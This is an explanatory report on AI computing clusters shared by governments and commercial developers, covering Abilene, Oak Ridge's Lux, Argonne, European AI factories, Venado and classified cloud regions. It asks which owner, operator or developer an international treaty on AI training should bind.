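# Computing clusters shared by governments and commercial AI developers, and whom a treaty should bind

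## Who owns, runs and uses a shared AI cluster?

A cluster is a large group of computers connected by a fast network so that they can work on one problem. Shared compute is a cluster or data center whose capacity serves both a government and commercial users, at the same time or in turn. Governments have long run clusters for weather forecasting and weapons research, and AI companies now build very large ones of their own. Increasingly, companies also get time on government supercomputers, and cloud firms run data centers for secret government work. A shared cluster usually involves other parties besides its owner, so if states ever agree to limit or monitor the training of AI models, they will have to decide which of the parties the agreement binds.

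### Training runs and how to count them

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are random when training starts. The computers take a batch of text, calculate the model's predictions, measure how far they are from the actual text, and work backwards to find how each weight should change to reduce the error. They adjust all the weights slightly, then repeat the process with the next batch. A training run is this whole process, from the first batch to the last. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

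Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, it performs. For the usual design of language model, a rule of thumb puts this total at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight per token for the prediction and four for the backward calculation. A hypothetical model with 170 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 10²⁵ FLOP.

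No single chip can do this in a useful time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centers, puts one Texas site at 2.02 × 10²¹ operations a second, or about 1,019,000 times the speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. These figures imply that one H100 would need about 160 years for 10²⁵ operations, and 100,000 of them would need about 14 hours. Both times assume peak speed at low (8-bit) precision. Real runs take much longer, partly because chips wait for data and for one another. A single chip also lacks the memory for a large model. At two bytes each, 170 billion weights fill 340 gigabytes, while a standard H100 holds 80. Developers therefore spread the model and its data over many chips, which must exchange results at every step, so a slow network can waste much of the chips' capacity.

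FLOP, the total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOPS, the number per second. Oracle, the software and cloud company, advertises up to 16 zettaFLOPS of peak performance for its largest clusters, which is a rate of 16 × 10²¹ operations a second. The rate depends on the hardware, so anyone who knows which chips are in the building can estimate it. The total also depends on how long a job ran and how efficiently, so a small cluster can reach the same total as a large one by running for longer. A treaty that counted FLOP would therefore require information about both the job and the hardware, and different organisations may hold each.

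### Five roles

Five roles recur around every large cluster:

- The owner holds title to the chips and servers.
- The operator runs the machine day to day, schedules its jobs and controls access.
- The developer designs and directs the training of a model, whoever owns the hardware.
- The host supplies the land, building or power on which the cluster stands.
- The funder puts up the money, as lender, investor or public treasury.

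A national laboratory that trains its own models on its own supercomputer may fill nearly all of these roles at once. A developer that rents is also a tenant, a customer that uses part of a cluster under contract. Host and owner are separate roles because different firms often own the buildings and the chips.

### Abilene, where the roles come apart without a government

The site in Epoch AI's entry is in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained its flagship model GPT-6 Astra there and began releasing it in September 2026. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports that Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that month that the training took place "at our site in Abilene". OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also calls it "our flagship Stargate site", Stargate being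 OpenAI's name for its data center program. But based on the companies' own statements, neither Oracle nor OpenAI appears to own the buildings.

Those came from a third company, Crusoe, which builds data centers. Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to fund the first two buildings on a campus of the energy company Lancium. Crusoe would design, build and operate them, and a single unnamed tenant had signed a long-term lease for all of the space. Crusoe did not name the buildings' owner in the announcement. In *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, an analysis for investors, Asplund describes Crusoe as co-owner of the site and Oracle as the company that leases it, so the joint venture is the most likely owner of the buildings. In May 2025, Crusoe and its partners expanded the venture to $15 billion and eight buildings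 (Crusoe, 2025).

Much of that money is borrowed. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), and led the group of lenders that provided a larger one for the second phase, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*.

Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. Safra Catz, then its chief executive, told investors in September 2025 that Oracle owns neither the property nor the buildings: "What we do own and what we engineer is the equipment" (*ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call*). Three months later, its finance chief said that capital spending goes overwhelmingly on equipment, while leases cover land, buildings and power (Fortune, 2025). Both were speaking of Oracle's data centers in general. For Abilene, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that Oracle delivered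 the first racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, and Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The general statement may not hold for every Oracle site from now on, because Magouyrk has since mentioned contracts under which customers bring their own hardware, though he did not connect these with Abilene.

It is harder to tell who operates the cluster. Crusoe's 2024 announcement describes Crusoe as operating the data center, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025) describes it as operating the complex for OpenAI and Oracle. But when the first phase opened, Crusoe (2025) reported that the campus was running on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the service through which Oracle rents out computers. Both accounts could be correct if Crusoe runs the building, including its power and cooling, and Oracle runs the cluster inside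 it. Oracle would then be the operator in the sense used in the list above. These statements don't specify how far OpenAI schedules its own jobs within the capacity it rents.

OpenAI is the developer. It trained and served Astra on a cluster of more than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training), according to a joint Nvidia and Oracle announcement of October 2026 carried by Investing News Network. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Crusoe designed each building at Abilene for up to 50,000 GPUs. If the whole run took place there, it must have used at least three buildings, and a person in any one of them would have seen only part of it.

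O'Brien (2026) reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* that Crusoe is putting up two more buildings on the same tract for Microsoft, with their own power plant. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* says that Microsoft owns the chips there and is also their likely user. A rule that applied to the owner of the hardware would therefore cover the probable developer in Microsoft's buildings, but in OpenAI's buildings it would cover a company that rents out the chips.

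Abilene is a commercial case, though states have some involvement. The asset management arm of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, co-led the funding round for Crusoe that Bloomberg reported, but such an investment falls far short of control over what runs on the machines. OpenAI describes Stargate as its own program, and the financing described above is private. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised Blue Owl, called Stargate a federal government initiative, presumably because the companies announced it at the White House with President Trump.

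### Sharing in time, in space and in the model

When a government joins such an arrangement, the users can share the cluster in three ways, each of which raises different problems for anyone checking what they do.

In the simplest form of sharing, users take turns on the same chips, and the operator clears the machine between users. Turns may last hours, as on a scientific supercomputer, or years, as in commercial leasing. Magouyrk told investors that customers had renewed, or Oracle had resold, all the GPU capacity that came up for renewal in the summer quarter of 2026, and that most of those GPUs were at least four years old. A chip can outlast its first contract and pass from a company to an agency, or back again, without leaving its rack. An inspector who sees it on a given day learns little about whose work it did the month before, unless there is a log the inspector has reason to trust.

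Users can also work at the same time in separate partitions, each of which may be some racks, a hall or a whole building. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said on the September 2025 call that some large customers buy their own Oracle cloud region, starting at $6 million for three racks, because they don't want to share it with other companies. Governments separate themselves further by using classified cloud regions, which are groups of data centers that a cloud company runs and the state has accredited for secret data. It can be hard to decide where one partition ends and another begins. Two partitions may have separate networks and guards but share a power supply, so a reading of the building's total consumption combines their use.

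The third kind of sharing needs no common hardware. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere or train it further. OpenAI trained Astra on Oracle's chips but also offers the model through AWS, Amazon's cloud business, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted. A defense ministry could similarly take weights that a company had trained on a commercial cluster and continue the training on secret data in a classified region. The training FLOP would then be split between two machines with different owners and perhaps different rules. A treaty would have to specify whether to add the two counts together and who must do so.

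### Why states ask for national security exemptions

An exemption is a clause that places some actors, places or uses outside a treaty's duties. Governments commonly want one for national security, partly to protect secrets. An outsider who learns how much compute an intelligence agency uses, and when, can guess at what it is working on. Training data might expose the agency's sources, and test results might show an adversary where a weapon fails. Governments also fear an uneven bargain, in which they open their own clusters while a rival hides some of its. And they believe they should choose their own means of national defense. But other states cannot see whatever an exemption covers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying.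 A wide exemption makes this harder in the cases that worry rivals most.

An exemption for "government" clusters or "national security agencies" depends on who is involved. It works well enough when one body owns, runs and uses the cluster, but becomes unclear when a government and a company divide those roles. A company may train a commercial model on a government machine such as Lux, a cluster at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, or an agency may rent one hall of a private data center. If a single government role is enough to exempt the whole cluster, a company could escape the treaty by selling an agency a few racks or taking a state fund as an investor. If every role must be governmental, the exemption would not cover secret work on chips that a cloud company owns, and states that rely on such companies would probably refuse to sign. Drafters could instead exempt particular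 jobs, but somebody would have to certify which jobs are secret, and the agency that wants the secrecy is usually best placed to know.

### The question for a treaty

No binding treaty limits AI training today. Harack and colleagues find that states are considering agreements on AI, and judge that checks on AI work in data centers could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. A treaty binds states, so each state would have to assign the treaty's duties to someone under its own law. At Abilene the candidates are Oracle, which owns the chips and probably controls access to them, Crusoe, which runs the building, and OpenAI, which decided what to train and for how long. The owner can report the number and location of the chips but may know little about the model. The operator can see jobs start and stop and can cut them off, though perhaps without knowing their purpose.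 The developer knows the purpose and the FLOP count, but can move its next run to a cluster in another country. Which of them should have to report a large training run, or stop it, when one of the parties involved is a government that wants the run kept secret?

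## How do companies get time on government supercomputers?

Companies in the United States have used government supercomputers for decades, mostly at Department of Energy (DOE) national laboratories. In the older arrangement, DOE pays for and owns the machine, while a contractor runs the laboratory. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, the contractor is UT-Battelle, a partnership of the University of Tennessee and the nonprofit research organisation Battelle. The laboratory's Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) operates the supercomputers. It has deployed seven flagship machines since 2004, according to OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025).

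The people who schedule jobs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory work for UT-Battelle, a contractor that manages the laboratory for the US Department of Energy but is not a government agency. Other contractors run Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. A treaty that placed duties on "operators" and exempted "government agencies" would have to specify whether the exemption covers these contractors.

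DOE offers free use of its scientific facilities to the proposals that reviewers judge best, according to its *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Company scientists can apply too, but they are generally expected to publish the results of free use. A company that wants to keep its results private pays instead, normally the full cost of its use. Either way, the company has no stake in the hardware, and the laboratory decides whether to admit it.

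### Co-investment since October 2025

On October 27, 2025, DOE announced a different model, in which the department and private partners invest in the same machine and share its computing power (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers*, 2025). DOE said this would cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months. The first example was Lux, a cluster at Oak Ridge with chips from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. DOE announced a second Oak Ridge machine, Discovery, the same day, but is buying it through its traditional procurement process, with delivery due in 2028.

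In Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*, a DOE official said that the department would host the computers, the companies would provide them and cover the capital spending, and both sides would share the computing power. The official said this applied to both Lux and Discovery, but it is hard to reconcile with DOE's own statement about Discovery, so it probably describes Lux better. The official also said that DOE intended these to be the first of many such partnerships.

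It isn't clear how much each side paid. AMD (2025) gave a combined figure of $1 billion in private and public funding for the two machines, without a breakdown. *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (Zhang, 2025) covered the nine machines that DOE had announced that week at three laboratories, and reported that the laboratories' spokespeople gave no further details of who was paying for what. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* later reported that HPE, the company that built Lux, made an in-kind investment of $37 million, crediting the trade site StorageReview for the figure.

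DOE gains speed and probably saves some public money. The benefit to a company is less obvious, since it could put the same chips in a commercial data center. ORNL's director, Stephen Streiffer, gave some reasons in ORNL's version of the announcement: the national laboratories hold curated data on national priorities, know how to apply AI to science, and have experience installing hardware at scale. A chip maker also gets a prominent customer and a place to tune its products on demanding work.

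Lux arrived faster than Discovery will, but later than early 2026, when DOE had planned to deploy it. In July, StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* still described it as under construction, with the first funded projects due to start in October. Lux opened to scientific users on November 16, 2026, a little over a year after the announcement.

### Lux and the Genesis Mission

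Lux has more than 4,000 of AMD's MI355X GPUs in more than 500 servers, with eight GPUs in each. OLCF gives Lux's peak speed for AI training as 20 exaFLOPS, or 20 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, at 8-bit precision. Lux is about a hundredth as fast as Abilene, the Texas site where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, based on Epoch AI's figure for Abilene.

Lux entered the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, in 14th place with 220.79 petaFLOPS (about 0.22 exaFLOPS). The ranking is based on speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which suits physical simulations. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, on which the same chips run many times faster, so a machine's rank is a poor guide to how large a model it could train.

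OLCF says that Lux supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server used for one hour). OLCF dedicates half of them to the Genesis Mission, a DOE program that began with an executive order in November 2025. The program brings together DOE, its 17 national laboratories, universities and companies, and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). The order also calls for training scientific models on federal datasets and for AI agents that test hypotheses, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. DOE has since begun to call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), so OLCF's label for Lux, "SI+HPC", means only that the machine is for AI and high-performance computing.

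AMD named three Genesis projects with time on Lux. One uses AI to help design fusion power plants, another forecasts river flow and water temperature in the Tennessee Valley, and the third is a "foundation model factory" for materials and manufacturing. The factory will presumably train models, so both halves of the machine may be used for training. Training runs in the public half would probably be small by commercial standards, but a treaty on training would still have to cover or exempt them.

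The two halves are shares of time, and OLCF does not tie them to particular racks. It says the sizes of the machine's partitions will change with demand. A paying company might have most of Lux one week and hardly any of it the next. HPE (2025) described the service as "cloud-like access" for researchers across the country, so most users will never enter the building. OLCF's job records would therefore be the main evidence of whose work was running.

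Lux has the same level of security controls as Frontier, Oak Ridge's current flagship, which allows it to handle export-controlled data. OLCF plans to add support for protected health information and for data under the stricter US rules on arms exports. Defense contractors could then do unclassified work on a machine that also runs civilian science and commercial AI. A treaty that exempted only classified work would still cover their jobs. If it exempted all defense work, their jobs would fall outside it, and OLCF would have to separate them from the machine's other jobs.

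### What AMD may do with its share

Accounts differ on who can use the remaining 1.75 million node-hours. The Vanguard USA reported that ORNL said at the opening they would be available to AMD, while TechRadar described them as up for sale. OLCF's terms are consistent with both. The facility reserves this half for paid access by public and private partners. AMD will use it for development and testing, and will also offer part of the reserved time to new partners and help them tune their work.

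A company buying time commits to at least 175,000 node-hours every six months and pays DOE's rate for proprietary use. Projects last from six months to five years. The company can use its hours for anything from single-node jobs to jobs that fill nearly the whole machine. OLCF gives the example of 3,200 GPUs for eighteen days, and claims that no other system offers GPUs on this scale without a long-term reservation. Companies apply through OLCF.

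It's harder to tell who pays whom. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputers on a personal website, understands that AMD will buy time from ORNL on some sort of cost-recovery basis. That would fit OLCF's terms, but Lockwood cites no contract. The terms also don't specify whether a new partner would sign with OLCF, AMD or both, or how much influence AMD has over who gets access.

These terms don't rule out training a commercial model. OLCF advertises the machine for AI training and allows proprietary work, so a company could presumably use its hours to train a model and keep the weights. AMD could do the same as part of its testing, since training a large model is a good way to test AI chips. AMD, which already supplies, co-funds and uses the cluster, could then also become a developer there.

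### Who owns Lux, and where Oracle went

OLCF operates Lux for DOE at a DOE laboratory, but DOE, ORNL and AMD did not say in their announcements who owns the chips and servers.

The DOE official told Reuters that companies would provide the machines, which suggests that AMD or HPE might own some of them. But "provide" could also mean donate, lease or sell at a discount. Lockwood's account suggests that DOE is the owner, because a company would not normally buy time on hardware it already owned, although AMD could own the chips and still pay the laboratory for power and staff. Only the contract would settle the question, and until someone publishes it, other states could not tell whom a treaty duty on the owner of Lux would bind.

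Oracle's part is also uncertain. OLCF wrote in October 2025 that Lux would use Oracle's cloud service, and AMD listed Oracle's cloud unit among its developers. Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026, though ORNL's version of the announcement still names Oracle once in its introduction, but not in its description of Lux. In July 2026 HPE wrote that it would deliver Lux with AMD and Oak Ridge, and AMD's release in November credited DOE, ORNL and HPE. Neither Lockwood nor these later statements give a reason for the change. Oracle may have withdrawn, or the laboratory may have found that it didn't need Oracle's software. If Oracle's service had run the cluster, Lux might have had two operators, one of them a commercial cloud company.

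### How large a model could the paid half train?

OLCF gives the number of nodes only as "500+", but TechRadar estimated that the machine has about 4,030 GPUs, or 504 nodes, by dividing its 64-bit peak speed by AMD's rating for one GPU. If all of these nodes ran every hour of the year, they would supply 4.4 million node-hours. OLCF's figure is 3.5 million, which presumably allows for maintenance and for nodes kept for permanent services.

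Dividing 20 exaFLOPS among 504 nodes gives each about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 1.43 × 10²⁰ in an hour. An efficiency of 40% of peak speed is a fair assumption for a well-tuned run, and perhaps a generous one at 8-bit precision. The paid half of Lux would then yield, in a year:

1.75 × 10⁶ node-hours × 1.43 × 10²⁰ FLOP per node-hour × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Chips of this kind do 16-bit arithmetic at about half the speed, which halves the total. The same assumptions give these figures for other amounts of time:

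| Time on Lux | Node-hours | FLOP at 8-bit | FLOP at 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest purchase (six months) | 175,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Paid half, one year | 1.75 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Whole machine, one year | 3.5 million | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

For scale, the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify the most capable general-purpose models, and California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

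A single run is unlikely to use the whole paid half of Lux, because AMD wants some of the time for its own tests and other partners will have bought blocks too. Even at 8-bit precision, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than nine months on half of the nodes. Using every node would shorten it to about 145 days but shut out the Genesis projects. A developer with access to a cluster like Abilene could finish the same run in about a day and a half at the same efficiency. Companies that train the largest models therefore have little reason to train them on Lux.

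A company could reach the lower threshold with the smallest purchase that OLCF accepts, which comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP at 8-bit precision, or with two such purchases at 16-bit precision. That is enough to train the hypothetical model with 170 billion weights from the earlier example. Training would take under three weeks on 3,200 GPUs or six months on about 320, and the slower run would be easy to overlook among other jobs. OLCF could still estimate the run's size because it knows how many nodes each job used and for how long.

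However, the operator's records might not cover all of a model's training. If partners also have time on Frontier, OLCF invites them to create datasets there, save them to storage that Frontier shares with Lux, and train on them with Lux. The treaty's drafters would have to decide whether the computing that produced the data counts towards the total.

### A 100,000-GPU center at Argonne

The day after it announced Lux, DOE proposed a much larger shared machine called Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. It also planned a smaller system, Equinox, with 10,000 of them and delivery due in 2026. DOE planned to build both at Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes shared investment and computing power, as at Lux, and says Oracle would give DOE's researchers access to its own AI computers in the meantime.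 Zhang noted that DOE gave no date for Solstice.

The plan seems to have changed since. In July 2026, Argonne asked companies, universities and others how they might help build and use a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its grounds. The center would offer computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as the anchor partner supplying the chips (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Argonne expects private money to pay for much of it, and estimates that the first phase will need at least $6 billion of private finance over its first 18 months. Smith mentions neither Solstice nor Oracle, but the laboratory, the number of GPUs and the chip supplier all match, so the center is probably Solstice under another name or a replacement for it.

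Argonne asked who could contribute equipment and infrastructure, and who might want to use, co-fund or reserve capacity. It was also interested in a consortium through which universities and medical centers could get more computing power than they could afford alone. Replies were due by August 21. Such requests are not binding, and Argonne had not yet chosen a governance model.

Reservable capacity would matter far more at this center than on Lux. Even if each GPU were only as fast as one of Lux's, 100,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days at 40% efficiency. A company that reserved a tenth of the center could do it in about two months. Argonne describes the center as a resource for science, engineering and medicine, so it may exclude general commercial training. But the consortium has to attract $6 billion, so it may want paying customers, most obviously AI developers.

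Private investment also makes DOE less likely to own the chips. Investors who put up billions usually want title to the equipment or a claim on it, so a private company might own the cluster while Argonne supplied the site and some of the users. DOE would then be closer to a landlord, like the armed forces when they lease land on their bases for private data centers.

### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

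European governments have kept more of the ownership public. The EU and participating states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which owns the large machines wholly or in part. A national computing center operates each one. The EU's "AI factories" combine such machines with training and support for companies, and small firms and start-ups can apply for free computing time.

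HPE is building a €55 million system for HammerHAI, a project in Stuttgart. The system is meant for researchers and industry, including start-ups that would otherwise rent from commercial clouds. According to HPE, the funders are EuroHPC, a German federal ministry and a ministry of the state of Baden-Württemberg. Stuttgart's High-Performance Computing Center coordinates the group of academic centers that leads the project. Companies are involved as suppliers and users, whereas AMD co-funds Lux and has time on it. The HammerHAI system is also smaller, with an advertised peak of more than 15 exaFLOPS for inference, compared with 40 for Lux.

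Companies have trained language models on EuroHPC supercomputers. The French developer Mistral AI thanked the operators of Leonardo, in Italy, when it released its first model in 2023. Silo AI, a Finnish company that AMD later bought, trained its Poro models on LUMI in Finland with researchers from the University of Turku. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, won two million GPU-hours on LUMI in a European Commission competition and released the resulting model openly. In each case a public center operated the hardware and a private company developed the model, alone or with others, so a treaty that exempted publicly owned clusters would also have exempted the companies' training.

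The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, about the size of the proposed center at Argonne. The Commission wants public bodies and companies to finance them together, with much of the money coming from private investors. Ownership and access would then depend on each site's agreement, and Europe's public model would move closer to the American one.

### Venado, a government machine that runs a company's models

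Companies can also put their models on a government machine without renting time on it. Venado, a supercomputer built in 2024 at Los Alamos, has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. It spent its first year on open research such as materials science, then moved to a classified network in 2025. By August of that year it was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. The NNSA says the work includes studying how plutonium ages and protecting against biological threats.

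The Venado arrangement reverses the usual exchange, with a company supplying the model and the government supplying the computer and the questions. OpenAI has made similar offers to the Genesis Mission, including $4 million of access to its coding tool for about 2,000 researchers. But those researchers use OpenAI's service, whereas Venado runs the models inside a classified network.

Neither organisation has described any training on Venado. The NNSA wrote that the machine was "running" the models, and OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that it had "deployed" them there, words that normally refer to inference. The hardware could also support training. The GPU in each of Venado's chips is of the same generation as the H100 and roughly as fast, so the whole machine could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months at 40% efficiency. Adapting an existing model to secret data would take far less computation.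 If Los Alamos did this with the weights it already holds, a government laboratory would have altered a model that OpenAI trained, and people without clearance might never learn of the change.

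## What runs in the classified clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google?

In a classified cloud region, a cloud company usually owns the computers and agencies rent time on them, unlike at Los Alamos, where the government owns the computer and OpenAI supplies the model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell classified cloud services to the US government. Most of their customers are intelligence agencies and parts of the Defense Department, but private defense contractors have also been able to rent from Amazon since June 2026.

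### How a classified region is built

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs separate regions for Secret and Top Secret data. AWS describes its Top Secret cloud as dedicated infrastructure with "complete physical and network isolation", supported around the clock by US citizens with security clearances. Each region has several data centers, and the regions are far apart so that work can continue if one fails.

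The region is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the public internet. An agency reaches it from its own secure network over a private line. Software updates and new model weights must enter through a controlled transfer point or on physical media. An AI company that sends its weights into the region therefore cannot monitor them unless its own cleared staff work there or the agency reports back.

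Customers inside a region are probably less completely separated from each other. Ordinary commercial clouds use software to keep customers' data apart on shared hardware, and agencies working at the same classification level could share machines in the same way. AWS doesn't publish how it divides the chips among them.

Government officials must approve a cloud region's security before an agency puts secret data in it. The Defense Department grades cloud services by impact level (IL), with higher numbers for more sensitive data. IL5 covers sensitive but unclassified information (Fortune, 2026), and IL6 covers data classified Secret. The Pentagon also refers to IL7 networks, which presumably handle Top Secret data. Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, a policy of the Director of National Intelligence, under which an official weighs a system's risks and formally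 accepts them. AWS designed its Secret region to meet both IL6 and the directive.

These approvals concern data protection. Assessors want to know who can enter the building, who can log in and how the operator would handle a breach, but they don't need to know how large a model a customer trains. The government may therefore know a region in great detail without knowing how many FLOP customers perform there.

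Amazon operates its regions and appears to own the hardware in them, since it describes the regions as its own investment and tells agencies that they can pay for use instead of buying servers. The agency controls its own data and accounts and decides what to run. Unlike a commercial tenant, the government also decides which Amazon employees get clearances and can withdraw the region's accreditation. A treaty might treat those powers as state control, even if Amazon owns the chips.

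### Amazon's regions and the plan for 1.3 gigawatts

Amazon's classified business began in 2013 with a $600 million contract from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to serve all the US intelligence agencies, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017. It has since added a western region at each level, for a total of at least four classified regions.

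On November 24, 2025, Amazon announced a much larger expansion (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities*, 2025). It plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for government customers. A recent Nvidia GPU needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so 1.3 gigawatts could supply about 650,000 of them, though some of the capacity will go to Amazon's own Trainium chips. Amazon will divide the capacity among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud (unclassified) regions, but hasn't said how much each will get.

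Most of this was still a plan in late 2026. Amazon had intended to break ground during the year, and in June Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public sector business, still described the 1.3 gigawatts as a goal. Amazon does not appear to have announced completing any data center under the plan. It already listed its newest classified region, Secret-West, when it announced the $50 billion, so that money can't have paid for the region.

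In August 2026 Amazon and Nvidia announced a plan to build "AI factories" for the US government, with 100,000 GPUs for work at IL6 and above. ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* reports that AWS also intends to install two million more Nvidia GPUs around the world in 2027 and 2028. It isn't clear whether the 100,000 are among them or when they will arrive. The center proposed for Argonne would also have 100,000 GPUs and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days, while Venado would need more than a year and a half. The plan would give classified users a cluster on the scale that commercial developers use for their largest models.

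These AI factories are unrelated to the EU's, but AWS already had a product of the same name. NVIDIA described that product as equipment that AWS operates inside the customer's own data center, and Amazon offers it to governments at every level of classification. An agency that bought one would be the host, and Amazon would be the operator. The 100,000 GPUs may not follow this model, because Amazon wrote that they would be "on AWS's secure infrastructure", which suggests Amazon's own sites.

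### A secret cloud for private firms

On June 30, 2026, AWS opened its Secret regions to private companies that do classified work of their own. AWS Secret Cloud for Industry serves contractors, research institutions and others in the National Industrial Security Program, the government's scheme for private organisations that handle classified information. These organisations previously had to build and maintain secure computer rooms on their own premises. AWS says the service cuts the time to set up a classified system from months to days. Northrop Grumman, which makes bombers and missiles, was the first contractor to use it.

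Two Pentagon agencies worked with AWS on the service for several years, according to MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which buys and approves much of the department's computing, gave the service a provisional authorization at IL6. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency supervises contractors' security, and AWS uses the compliance rules that the agency already applies to contractors' own secure rooms.

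It's harder to tell how separate the contractors' machines are from the government's. Infobae's *AWS invertirá USD 1.000 millones para llevar inteligencia artificial a la seguridad* (2026) describes a physically and logically isolated environment, while Levy said at the launch that contractors get "their own tenancy within the AWS Secret region". Both could be true if the contractors have their own servers in the same buildings.

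Levy also mentioned engineers who need to train models on sensitive operational data, so AWS expects training as well as inference. Northrop Grumman could train a model for a weapon on Amazon's chips without any government body owning, operating or renting the hardware. An exemption for government clusters would probably not cover that run, though the data might be as secret as the Air Force's own. An exemption for classified work could put a run outside the treaty even if private parties filled all five roles.

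### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's equivalents are Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret, which it opened to customers in 2021. Microsoft says that both are separate from its public cloud and that cleared US personnel run them. For the purposes of a treaty, they look much like Amazon's regions, because one company both owns and operates them.

Google's main product for this market, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, is instead a package of hardware and software that can run in a customer's own data center without any connection to Google. The company announced in 2025 that the product had authorization for Secret and Top Secret work and that its Gemini models would run on it. An agency that installs the equipment hosts it and might also own it, depending on the contract, while Google or a partner firm can operate it. A rule about owners could therefore cover one agency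 but not another that runs the same model for the same purpose, only because the first bought its hardware from Google and the second rents from Microsoft.

### The contracts that pay for the clouds

The intelligence agencies buy cloud services under a contract called Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E). The CIA awarded it in 2020 to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. Amazon is now using the contract to offer the agencies up to $1 billion in credits, available until October 2030, if they move more of their work to AWS.

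The Pentagon's counterpart is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract worth up to $9 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have competed for orders under it since 2022 and won more than $3.9 billion worth, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace*. The Department of the Navy announced orders with all four in June 2026 and noted that the contract covers every level of classification.

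DISA invited bids for a successor contract in September 2026. The contract could be worth $21.6 billion over ten years, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*, and offers were due on October 6. DISA expects to choose the winners in the summer of 2027, judging by the schedule in MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*. DISA asked in its draft documents for AI services at all classification levels, including tools for training models.

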